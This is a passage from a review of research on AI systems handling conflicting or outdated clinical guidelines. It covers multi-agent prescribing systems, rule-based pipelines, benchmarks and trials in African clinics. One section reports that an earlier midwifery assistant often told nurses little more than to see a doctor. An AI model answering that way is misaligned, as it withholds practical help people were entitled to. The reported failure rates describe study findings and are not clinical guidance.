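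The extra steps did not always help. The last patient had received a stent two months earlier and needed urgent surgery for a lung mass. He had to stop clopidogrel to limit bleeding, but stopping it could let a clot block the stent. The correct advice, to stop it five days before surgery, appeared in all four direct answers, two of the single agents' answers and three of the teams'. The teams' advice for this patient was more complete overall, particularly that of the team built on Mistral, which included a short-acting drug to protect the stent while he was off clopidogrel.

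Wu and colleagues conclude that a single agent does as well as a team, but four cases are too few to rule out a worthwhile advantage for teams, especially as the teams did better on the surgical patient. The experiment also used older models, so it is more useful for showing how the designs fail than for ranking them. The advice was mostly correct but left out necessary steps, which is also the usual fault of doctors working without such software.

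In an earlier design, every specialist agent wrote a plan at the start and the system merged them. The combined plans contained unnecessary drugs and created new conflicts, much as happens when a doctor applies several single-disease guidelines at once. Wu and colleagues avoided this by calling in specialist agents only after the GP agent had found a particular conflict.

### Prescriptions with no known interactions

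In *PRISMATIC*, Ling, Lu and Chen (2026) tested a team of agents on a much larger set of real hospital records from the public MIMIC-IV database. The system reads a patient's admission note and proposes a prescription. One agent then looks for drug interactions, unsuitable drugs and wrong doses, while another checks that the prescription treats every problem without duplication. The system revises the prescription until an evaluating agent accepts it.

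In one example, a 67-year-old man with diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and early Alzheimer's disease complains of muscle pain. The system evaluates ibuprofen, detects that it interacts with his warfarin, and replaces it with paracetamol. It also changes his cholesterol drug, a possible cause of the pain.

Depending on the underlying model, between 97% and 99% of the system's prescriptions contained no pair of drugs known to interact, compared with 89% when GPT-4o answered directly. The agent that checks safety appears to account for most of the improvement, because without it the figure for the GPT-4o version fell from 98% to 79%, below GPT-4o's score on its own.

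This measure rewards caution more than good treatment, since a blank prescription would score 100%. It also treats every interaction as a failure, although doctors sometimes combine interacting drugs deliberately, as with aspirin and clopidogrel after a stent. It compares drugs only with each other, so ibuprofen for a woman with heart failure would pass if it didn't interact with her other drugs. The system does check for such problems, but this score doesn't measure how well.

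Ling and colleagues also compared the prescriptions with those written by the hospital's doctors. At best, 13.58% matched exactly, and among the most complex patients no version exceeded 2%. The best version included 57% of the drugs the doctors prescribed. These measures are strict, since a different but equally good drug counts as an error and the doctors' choices may not have been ideal. But some differences were real omissions, such as drugs for nausea.

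The paper describes PRISMATIC's 13.58% exact-match rate as more than double the next best result from another method, but its table lists 9.86% for a model trained on medical text, so the improvement is closer to two-fifths. PRISMATIC also adjusted its priorities over thousands of cases by comparing its prescriptions with the doctors', which the directly prompted models couldn't do. Without this adjustment, its exact-match rate fell to 8.56%, below the medical model's.

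### Using the model to read and rules to decide

Both kinds of team leave the treatment decision to a language model. In another design, the model only extracts facts from the patient's record, and a program applies the guideline. Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, and Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested versions of this design.

In CPGPrompt, a language model converts a guideline into a decision tree, which people then check. For each patient, the model answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a severe headache that peaks within seconds). If a diagnosis requires two features out of three, the model judges whether each is present, and a program counts those that are. The program records every question and answer, so a doctor can find where a wrong decision began.

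Deng and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 323 invented patients and three guidelines, on headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. The program identified every patient who needed a referral, but all 99 back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed one, so a program that referred everyone would have scored almost as well. The headache cases were a better test because 30 of the 128 patients did not need a referral. The program apparently referred about 21 of those 30. It often misread phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", and because the tree's first questions are about emergencies, one mistaken "yes" could end the process.

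Choosing the right pathway was harder. On a scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. The prostate guideline relies heavily on blood test results, which leave less room for interpretation than a patient's description of pain.

Lu and colleagues' system, MedDEx, has the program do more of the work. The language model fills in a fixed list of facts about the patient. The program uses these to calculate any further facts the guideline requires, such as the stage of a cancer, then follows the decision tree to one or more permitted treatments. Finally, the model writes a plan within those limits. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the program's rules, which the researchers checked against the source guidelines. This could reduce the need for expert labour, which has held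 back computable guidelines, though Lu and colleagues say their checks were not an independent clinical validation.

Their most informative experiment used records of people with lung cancer. They gave a language model and the program the same patient facts and cancer stage, and asked each to choose among nine treatment situations, such as advanced cancer with no previous treatment. They took the reference answers from the treating doctors' plans.

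| Who chooses the situation | Exact agreement with the doctors' plans |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of the situations | 38.3% |
| Model with the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% |
| Model with the rules and step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| Model with the rules, reasoning and nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| Program with fixed rules | 79.9% |

The program's large advantage depends on how finely the answers are divided. When Lu and colleagues scored broader groups of situations, the model reasoning step by step matched the program at 94.2%. They also tested only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model). A current commercial model might follow written rules much more accurately.

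Fixed rules have advantages even if a larger model closes the gap. The program always gives the same answer for the same facts, and a doctor can see whether an error came from the reading of the record or from the rules. This approach also needs fewer model calls. On one set of questions, MedDEx used two per patient, compared with about 21 for a simulated team.

MedDEx is weak at reading patient information. When the researchers replaced the fixed list of facts with a free-text summary and let the model estimate the stage, the unchanged rules matched the doctors' choice of treatment situation in only 24.7% of cases, down from 67.0% for the full system. Even with the fixed list, MedDEx determined the exact cancer stage correctly for at most 32% of patients, which was better than every other method tested but much too low to rely on.

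### When two rules apply

In CPGPrompt, Deng and colleagues included 63 patients who met more than one of a guideline's criteria. One is a 45-year-old man with a first episode of back pain and weakness in both legs. The recent pain points to routine care, but the weakness suggests that something is pressing on his nerves. CPGPrompt's decision tree puts urgent problems first, and its scoring counts the highest-priority action as correct. This is sensible here because he can be assessed urgently and still have his pain treated.

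MedDEx also checks its lung cancer rules in a fixed order. Suppose a patient has a mutation that a drug can target and only three tumours outside the lung. She matches two rules, one for cancers with such a mutation and one for cancers that have spread to only a few places. The program checks for the mutation first and never reaches the other rule, so her doctor would see a single recommendation, with no sign that another part of the guideline also applied.

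If the rules permit several treatments, MedDEx lets the language model choose. This happened often on MedGUIDE, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on clinical decision trees, where MedDEx beat the best competing method by less than half a percentage point. On another set of cases, where the guideline led to a definite conclusion, MedDEx scored 96%, compared with 84% for the best competitor using the same underlying model.

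Both systems apply one guideline at a time. For the woman with arthritis, heart failure and kidney disease, they could apply all three guidelines perfectly and still return contradictory advice. Xie and Du's solver could detect the contradiction, but it has no method for choosing between the recommendations. Xie and Du suggest that software needs a hierarchy of diseases to settle such cases, but they don't supply one.

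Language models may be able to help experts write that hierarchy but probably can't replace them. *GUIDE* (2026) used language models to help update real guidelines and found that human experts still had to settle disputes and balance competing considerations. A hierarchy that always ranked heart failure above arthritis would rule out an NSAID even for someone with mild heart failure and disabling pain who understood the risk and wanted the drug.

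## Tests of language models given sources that disagree

Guidelines from different countries can give different advice for the same patient, and so can the old and new editions of one guideline. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested how seven of Google's Gemini models handle both kinds of disagreement. They used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that summarises treatment for each disease and has US and international editions.

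### American and international guidance

The two editions differ on 82 of the topics in the study. A Gemini model compared them, picked out the differences that would change a patient's care, and wrote a fictional case for each one. The 731 resulting cases each have one correct answer under the United States edition and another under the international edition.

One patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years. The US edition recommends a statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The international edition follows NICE here and offers a statin routinely only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%, so she wouldn't get one.

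The researchers told each model which region the patient was in and asked for a management plan. Another Gemini model graded the plan on a four-point scale, and only the top grade counted as following the guideline. On average, the models followed the US guidance 11.1 percentage points more often than the international guidance.

In international cases, models sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number or Hartmann's solution for an intravenous fluid, but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A doctor in London could easily miss this failure by taking the vocabulary as a sign that the advice was local too.

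### Guidance that has changed

The second test used 630 cases about recent changes to the US edition. The researchers compared its December 2025 and September 2026 versions and found clinically important changes in 140 of 283 revised topics. One case describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. The newer guidance lowered the risk threshold for recommending drugs to such patients from 10% to 7.5%, so he should now start treatment.

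The table shows how often the plans followed the correct guidance, averaged over the seven models. Several figures are derived from the changes that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

| What the model received | US cases | International cases | Recently changed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 69.2% | 58.1% | 70.9% |
| The case and web search results | 68.8% | 62.3% | 75.5% |
| The case and the right guideline | 82.4% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
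| The case and the wrong guideline | Lower than with the case alone | Lower than with the case alone | Lower than with the case alone |

Web search helped with international cases and recently changed guidance but not with US cases. It helped much less than giving the model the right guideline. A single search can miss a recent revision or return American and older pages alongside the right one.

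The last row shows the results when the researchers deliberately supplied the outdated edition or the edition for the other region. All seven models did worse than they had with no guideline. A hospital that left an old edition in its document library could therefore get worse advice than one with no library. But the tendency to follow supplied text is useful when the text is right, and Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that a hospital needs it to steer a model towards local practice.

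Even when given the right guideline, the models failed in 18% of US cases and 23% of international ones. The guideline's length seems to be part of the reason. On a separate set of 3,200 cases, the best model followed the guidance 96.2% of the time when it received only the relevant extract and 92.4% when it received the whole document, which also covers many other kinds of patients.

Gemini models wrote the cases, took the test and marked the answers, which could favour them. The researchers checked the marking against doctors' ratings of 200 plans and found 89% exact agreement, but those plans came from the general cases, not from the two tests described here. They also tested only the smaller and faster Gemini models. The differences between rows are probably more reliable than the percentages, because every row uses the same cases and marker.

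### Studies that reach opposite conclusions

In both of Google's tests, the patient's location or the date determines which guidance is right. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models a harder task, in which they had only the evidence to go on. The evidence consisted of abstracts (short summaries of research papers), usually four for each question. The 3,602 questions fall into four groups:

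- **Compatible evidence (1,440 questions):** the findings agree or add to one another.
- **Apparent conflict (901):** the findings look opposed, but the researchers studied different conditions, such as different types of cell.
- **Real conflict (780):** the findings contradict each other, and nothing in the abstracts explains why. The paper calls this "substantive conflict".
- **Insufficient evidence (481):** the abstracts don't answer the question.

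One real conflict is about how ANP, a hormone from the heart, affects renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. Some studies in rats found that ANP stimulates renin, and others found that ANP inhibits it.

The models first had to classify each question by group. They recognised 80.5% of the compatible sets but only 50.6% of the real conflicts. They classed 34.9% of real conflicts as merely apparent and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible, so they often understated the disagreement.

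The models then answered the questions, and another language model gave each answer two marks. The first was for behaviour, which included citing the evidence accurately, avoiding self-contradiction and, for a real conflict, choosing a side and justifying the choice. The second was for agreement with a reference answer that human reviewers had approved. On the three groups of questions other than real conflicts, the four strongest models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, earned each mark at least 87% of the time. On real conflicts, agreement with the reference answer ranged from 4.10% for the weakest of the eight models to 33.85% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These low figures come from a version of the test in which the researchers told the models beforehand that the conflict was real and that they should choose a side.

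A language model also classified the 5,376 answers that disagreed with the reviewers. It attributed 69.16% of them to a failure to choose a conclusion and only 1.49% to a misreading of the evidence. The stronger models chose a conclusion more often. Of Gemini 3.6 Flash's unsuccessful answers, 31.59% chose no conclusion and 41.86% chose one that an abstract supported but the reviewers had not selected.

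### Telling the model that the conflict is real

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also ran the test without telling the models the type of conflict or how to handle it. The table shows the average results of all eight models on the 780 real conflicts in both versions.

| Share of answers that | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a side and justified the choice | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Made only claims that the abstracts support | 75.2% | 71.4% |
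| Did not contradict themselves | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| Passed every behaviour check | 5.0% | 15.1% |
| Agreed with the reviewers' conclusion | 12.9% | 13.8% |

The instruction led more models to take a side but barely increased their agreement with the reviewers. It also made unsupported claims and self-contradiction more common. Some answers stated a conclusion and then withdrew it when listing the limitations. About half of the answers that reached the reviewers' conclusion still failed at least one behaviour requirement.

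The wording of the instruction could have lowered agreement. It told models not to use "quality rankings", which a model might interpret as a ban on giving a large trial more weight than a small one. The researchers therefore reworded it for 100 of the questions to say that comparing study designs was allowed. Agreement rose from six answers to nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They tested the new wording only on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the lowest agreement, so it might have helped a stronger model more.

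### Whether the hedging was wrong

Under the test's marking rules, any answer that declines to choose between conflicting studies fails, "even if scientifically defensible". The reviewers were supposed to keep only questions for which one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example by a randomised trial when the opposing evidence was preliminary. In such a case, a model that only lists both findings leaves out the useful information that one is better supported. The question about ANP and renin looks less clear-cut. The reference answer is that ANP inhibits renin, and a model that reported an unresolved disagreement among the rat studies would fail.

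The way the researchers built the test also suggests that many of the reference answers are open to dispute. They started with 1,500 candidate questions in each of the first three groups. Two reviewers and an automatic filter kept 1,440 of the compatible questions but only 780 of the real conflicts. The reviewers also judged conclusions that software had proposed, which makes agreement easier than if each reviewer had to reach a conclusion independently.

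In another example, the abstracts disagree about whether a gene variant raises or lowers the risk of bowel cancer. The reference answer is that it raises the risk, but Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that it lowers it, citing a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. A meta-analysis usually deserves more weight than a single study, so the model's answer may be the better one, but it didn't count as agreeing with the reference.

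Most of the models also worked with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The researchers turned it off for GPT-6.1 Terra and the Qwen models and set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Reasoning might help a model weigh one study against another, so the same models could do better in ordinary use.

The agreement figures therefore measure how often a model picks the reviewers' side, and they probably overstate how often the models were wrong. The finding that models understate conflicts is stronger, because recognising a conflict doesn't require choosing a side. It still depends on the reviewers' labels, and real and apparent conflicts can be hard to tell apart.

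The results also don't fully apply to clinical guidelines. A question about a hormone in rats can stay open until someone does a better experiment, but a doctor whose patient is in pain has to do something that day, even if an assistant may reasonably decline to make the doctor's choice.

### Training knowledge against supplied text

When a language model answers a medical question, what it learned in training can conflict with the text in its input, and the model can follow either one when it should follow the other. The Gemini models often gave older or American advice when their input contained no guideline. Adding the wrong guideline led them to drop correct advice that they would otherwise have given.

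In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) measured both errors on the same set of questions. They collected 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, along with pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers. Experts had settled the correct answer to each question from scientific evidence. Each of the 920 pairs was a separate test case, in which the models answered the question with no page, with one page, and with both pages in each order.

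| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Correct page first, then incorrect | Incorrect page first, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Swapping the two pages changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, even though the evidence was identical. Retrieval systems usually order documents by how closely they match the search, which doesn't indicate which document is medically right. If GPT-4o received an arthritis guideline and a heart failure guideline together, its advice about ibuprofen might depend partly on which came first.

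Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training. When its own answer was wrong, it stayed wrong 38.3% of the time even with the correct page. When its own answer was right, the incorrect page changed it 31.9% of the time. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying too much on their training. But Meditron3-8B's own answer was wrong in only 17.6% of the 920 cases, so overall it failed more often by relying on an incorrect page. It gave up a right answer because of the incorrect page in roughly a quarter of all cases, and kept a wrong answer despite the correct page in about 7%.

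The prompt also told the models to answer from the page they received, so a model that gave the wrong answer after reading an incorrect page was partly following instructions. Accuracy without a page is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases and a program that always said "no" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4o. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at judging a web page, but the Gemini results suggest that the problem remains, at least when the misleading text is a real guideline.

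Suppose a search about the woman with arthritis, heart failure and kidney disease returns only the arthritis guideline, which recommends an NSAID. The model has almost certainly learned in training that NSAIDs can worsen heart failure, and she is safer if it relies on that knowledge. If she also had diabetes and the search returned a new guideline with a lower kidney function limit for an SGLT2 inhibitor, she would be better off if the model followed the guideline. A fixed rule that always trusts the model's training, or always trusts the retrieved text, will therefore be wrong for some patients.

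### Contradictory search results

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when retrieval returns conflicting research. They asked five models standard questions about medicines, such as what side effects a drug has, and compared the answers with official Australian patient leaflets. The models received five abstracts with each question. In one version, these were among the closest matches to the question. In the others, they were the abstracts that contradicted the rest of the search results most or least.

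The paper reports that word overlap with the leaflets fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the closest matches, but its results table shows a drop of about 12%. Much of that drop may be unrelated to contradiction, since overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, probably because they were less relevant. The difference between the most and least contradictory sets was only about 4%.

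Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, because "Do not take this with alcohol" and "Do take this with alcohol" share almost all their words. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that contradictions harm answers. *HealthContradict* is a better guide because it marks each answer as right or wrong.

### Outdated advice

A model's training text includes old and new guidelines, often with little to show which has replaced which. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about real changes between guideline editions. Each offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.69% of the time and the outdated advice 15.05% of the time. Some smaller models chose the outdated advice about a quarter of the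 time.

The models did worse on newer guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually, with no sudden drop at the date their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer people have written about them yet. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, found that GPT-4o followed some recommendations published after its release, partly because new editions often repeat old advice. This may help explain why accuracy does not collapse after the training data ends. That date alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's advice is current, since the model may have missed a change made the year before it and still be right about a guideline published last week.

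Guan and colleagues also asked the models what earlier editions of the guidelines had recommended. The models' accuracy on these questions was about a quarter to a half of their accuracy on current advice. Past recommendations matter less for choosing a treatment today, but a doctor might want to know whether a drug that a patient started in 2018 followed the guidelines of the time. Adding search tools changed accuracy by between −3.15% and +14.14%, so search did not reliably solve the problem.

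Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, took 195 current recommendations, mostly about HIV and diabetes, and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. They then asked seven models to judge the recommendations one at a time. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones, so it must have accepted both versions in many pairs.

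Old guidelines in the training text probably explain few of these errors, because the researchers had invented the outdated advice. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o tended to accept any plausible recommendation it was given. Ministral-8B seems to have done the opposite. It rejected 80% of the outdated advice, but its overall score implies that it also rejected most of the current advice. Neither model was very good at distinguishing outdated advice from current advice.

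Retrieving the current guidelines made every model tested with retrieval more likely to endorse current advice, but it made two small models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, worse at rejecting outdated advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues suggest that a retrieved document can make a flawed recommendation on the same subject seem more credible if the document doesn't stress the detail that rules the recommendation out. For example, a model that matches only the general subject might treat a passage about starting insulin as support for both the right dose threshold and a wrong one.

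Combining retrieval with extra training that taught the models to prefer the current version of each recommendation worked best. The combination cut Llama-3-8B's rate of contradictory judgements from 45% to 26%, whereas retrieval alone raised it to 70%. The researchers acknowledge that a model can memorise a fixed set of advice, so the improvement might not extend to guidelines outside the test. The extra training would also need repeating whenever a guideline changed.

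### Knowing the advice but not where it comes from

To check whether a model's recommendation is current and local, a doctor needs to know which guideline it comes from. Tan and colleagues tested whether models can identify the guideline. Their benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published by organisations in nine countries and regions and by two international bodies. A language model turned each recommendation into a conversation between a clinician and a patient.

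Eight models, the newest from August 2025, had to identify the recommendation in each conversation and name the guideline it came from. Depending on the model, they identified 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but named only 3.6% to 29.7% of the guidelines. GPT-5 named the most guidelines.

The first task is easier because the recommendation is already in the conversation, while the model has to recall the title from memory. Few doctors could recite the title of every guideline they follow either, but they usually know when they have forgotten one. A model may instead give a convincing title for the wrong document or for one that doesn't exist.

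Success also depended on where a guideline came from. Most models did best with titles from the United States, the United Kingdom and the World Health Organization. GPT-5 beat the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 in most regions but not on guidelines from mainland China. Four of the eight models couldn't name any guidelines from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body. This pattern fits the American advantage in Google's test, although that study compared treatment plans rather than titles.

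Tan and colleagues also removed the clinician's advice from each conversation and asked the models to supply it. The models' answers matched the guideline between 21.8% and 63.2% of the time. GPT-5 matched it on 61.25% of the 6,632 recommendations for which a mistake could cause severe harm within days, slightly below its overall 63.18%. The marking compared each answer only with the guideline behind the conversation, so a model that gave sound advice from another country's guideline could be marked wrong. For example, the American and British answers about a statin for the 46-year-old woman with diabetes are each correct in their own country, and a doctor who sees only "start a statin" can't tell which guideline the model has followed.

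## Studies of AI assistants in use

Benchmarks evaluate only the model's answer, but in a clinic a nurse or doctor then has to decide whether to act on it. Several recent studies have examined that decision, though most concern medical advice in general. The one that examined contradictory guidelines tested an assistant that has no users yet.

### Conflicting passages in an assistant for midwives

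*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where internet access is unreliable and many nurses who deliver babies lack midwifery training that meets international standards. The program runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 87 guideline documents for the three passages closest to the nurse's question, and a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, writes an answer that cites them. The documents come from the World Health Organization (WHO), NICE, the Tanzanian and Zanzibari authorities, and publishers of handbooks for clinics with few resources. A funding delay prevented the planned field test.

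Ren found the conflicts while testing whether models stick to the passages they receive. Ren gave three models the most relevant passages for each of 2,989 questions. A language model trained to detect unsupported claims flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 sorted these by type of error. In 16 cases, the real cause was that two passages disagreed, so an answer that followed one contradicted the other. Ren confirmed the wording of each conflicting pair against the original documents and published three examples.

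| Question | One source | Another source | Patient who gets different advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should a woman who vomits repeat her emergency contraceptive pills? | If she vomits within 3 hours (*A Book for Midwives*) | If she vomits within 2 hours (WHO contraception guidance) | Vomits after 2½ hours |
| When does active labour begin? | At 4 cm of dilatation (WHO teaching modules) | At 5 cm (WHO Labour Care Guide) | Dilated to 4½ cm |
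| When is the placenta late? | After 1 hour (WHO teaching modules) | After 30 minutes if staff actively manage its delivery, otherwise 1 hour (NICE) | No placenta 45 minutes after birth, with active management |

All three conflicts are disagreements about thresholds, and none involves a second disease. WHO adopted the 5 cm threshold for labour more recently, which may settle that conflict. The placenta conflict is partly a matter of definition, because NICE's limit is for a "prolonged third stage" of labour and the teaching modules' is for a "retained" placenta. For the woman who vomits after two and a half hours, a nurse would have to weigh the side effects of another dose, such as nausea, against the risk of pregnancy.

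Sixteen is a minimum, because the audit could find a conflict only if a model received both conflicting passages among its three and its answer then triggered a flag. Nobody has systematically compared the library's 63,650 passages with each other.

In normal use, the nurse's choice of words also affects which passages the program finds. Ren asked about the same pregnant patient twice, once with "severe nausea" and once with the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". The program retrieved different passages, and only the first answer named any anti-sickness drugs. Two nurses who phrase a question differently could therefore get conflicting advice, each with a genuine citation, and neither would know that the other guideline existed.

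Ren suggests three ways to handle conflicting guidelines: prefer the local or most recent one, show both with their sources, or warn the nurse about the conflict. The paper leaves that choice, and the question of whether the 16 differences matter medically, to future work with clinicians. The assistant's published instructions don't mention contradictory passages.

The instructions do require the model to give practical advice before recommending referral. In 33% of test cases, an earlier version told the nurse little more than to see a doctor. The new instructions cut this to 3% and raised the share of key facts included in the answers from 14% to 28%, but potentially harmful answers rose from 13% to 16%. Ren also looked for a signal for when the program should decline to answer. The obvious candidate, how closely a passage matches the question, was too unreliable.

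### Doctors who revised their plans

Bergamaschi and colleagues, whose benchmark compared American and international guidance, also tested whether AI advice improves doctors' plans. Nine primary care physicians worked through 200 written cases. For each case, one doctor wrote a plan, using ordinary reference works if they wished, then read a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. A Gemini model graded both versions against BMJ Best Practice.

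The share of plans that followed the reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The AI's advice moved 51 plans into a higher grade and six into a lower one. For specialist cases, the share doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%, so the advice seems to have helped most with work outside the doctors' usual field. One doctor rejected the AI's suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

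Some of the improvement may have little to do with the quality of the advice. Every doctor reviewed the case a second time, and no comparison group did so without the AI. The marking also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests. A doctor who sees patients regularly may write down the next two steps and leave the rest for another visit, whereas a model can easily list every possible test. The researchers also had not checked the automatic marker on plans that doctors wrote.

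### Why one reference guideline can't test a conflict

Even if every plan were marked perfectly, we would learn little from the marks about how the doctors or the AI handled conflicting guidelines. If the woman with arthritis, heart failure and kidney disease were one of the 200 cases, and her guidelines contained the simplified rules about NSAIDs, each plan's mark would depend on which guideline the researchers had chosen as the reference.

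| Plan | Marked against the arthritis guideline | Marked against the heart failure guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Give ibuprofen | Correct | Dangerous error |
| Avoid ibuprofen and say nothing about the conflict | Omission | Correct |
| Avoid ibuprofen, explain the conflict and discuss other ways to relieve her pain | Omission | Correct |

The last plan earns no credit in either column for recognising the conflict. If a doctor began with that plan and switched to ibuprofen on the AI's advice, the switch would count as an improvement under the arthritis guideline. The doctors could also raise their average by 20 points without changing how they handled conflicts, by gaining all of those points on cases where the guidelines agree.

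A better test would include patients to whom two guidelines apply, and several clinicians would agree beforehand on which plans are acceptable. Markers would check whether each plan mentioned the conflict between the guidelines and gave a sound reason for the choice made. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is a single publisher's view and that good care for patients with several conditions often departs from it.

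### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Since 2024, many of these officers have used AI Consult, an assistant built into the medical record. It uses a language model to look for mistakes in what the officer has typed.

Penda dealt with some disagreements between sources before using the model in patient care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's instructions include a summary of the relevant guidelines and details of how Penda's clinics work. During testing, the developers also stopped it from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't perform. An American guideline in the model's training data should therefore influence its advice less, but the instructions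 can't settle a conflict between two Kenyan guidelines unless someone has specified which takes priority.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers were using an early version of the system. The physicians judged that the management advice matched local guidelines in 1,455 cases (99%), but they found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%). Since only 14 cases departed from the guidelines, at least 101 of those 115 also contained advice that matched them. This is some of the clearest evidence that following guidelines does not ensure safety.

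Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes, even though the officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases. In 118 cases, however, the officers fully removed a risk in their own first notes after seeing the advice.

An earlier internal audit found no harmful advice in about 100 cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harmful.

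### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Penda redesigned the assistant in January 2025. The new version checks each stage of a visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must read the warning but can ignore it.

Penda randomly divided the clinical officers within each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared the 57 who had the new version with the 49 who didn't. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the assistant rated a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant.

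The published figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the assistant and 49% with it. These rates are high enough to question what the raters counted as an error. When two raters assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters also found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green signal. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

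The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance. It grew after managers began coaching the officers and showing them how often they left red warnings unresolved. In the trials of older software, doctors were less likely to follow advice, and few of those trials included a comparable effort to persuade them.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a larger test of the effect on patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the assistant and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or coming to harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

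| Outcome | With the assistant | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Higher rating for the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The treatment failure rate was slightly lower for officers without the assistant, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio favours those who had it. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the assistant group and 401 to the other. If clinics like this one had more treatment failures for other reasons, the unadjusted comparison would make the assistant look worse than it was. The odds ratio's interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the assistant prevented treatment failures. The researchers' estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

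An expert panel that reviewed 2,000 records found that the treatment plans did improve. Part of this could reflect better writing, because officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes. But treatment failure was hard to reduce, because most patients recover from a minor infection within two weeks whatever their treatment. The trial also had too few patients to detect anything smaller than a halving of the failure rate.

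The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28% of cases, so these officers' main problem was probably ignoring good advice.

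The trial provides very little evidence about guideline conflicts, because only 136 of the 9,347 patients (1.5%) were over 55. About 60% had a fever or an infection. The trial included almost no patients like the woman with arthritis, heart failure and kidney disease.

### Medication review on NHS records

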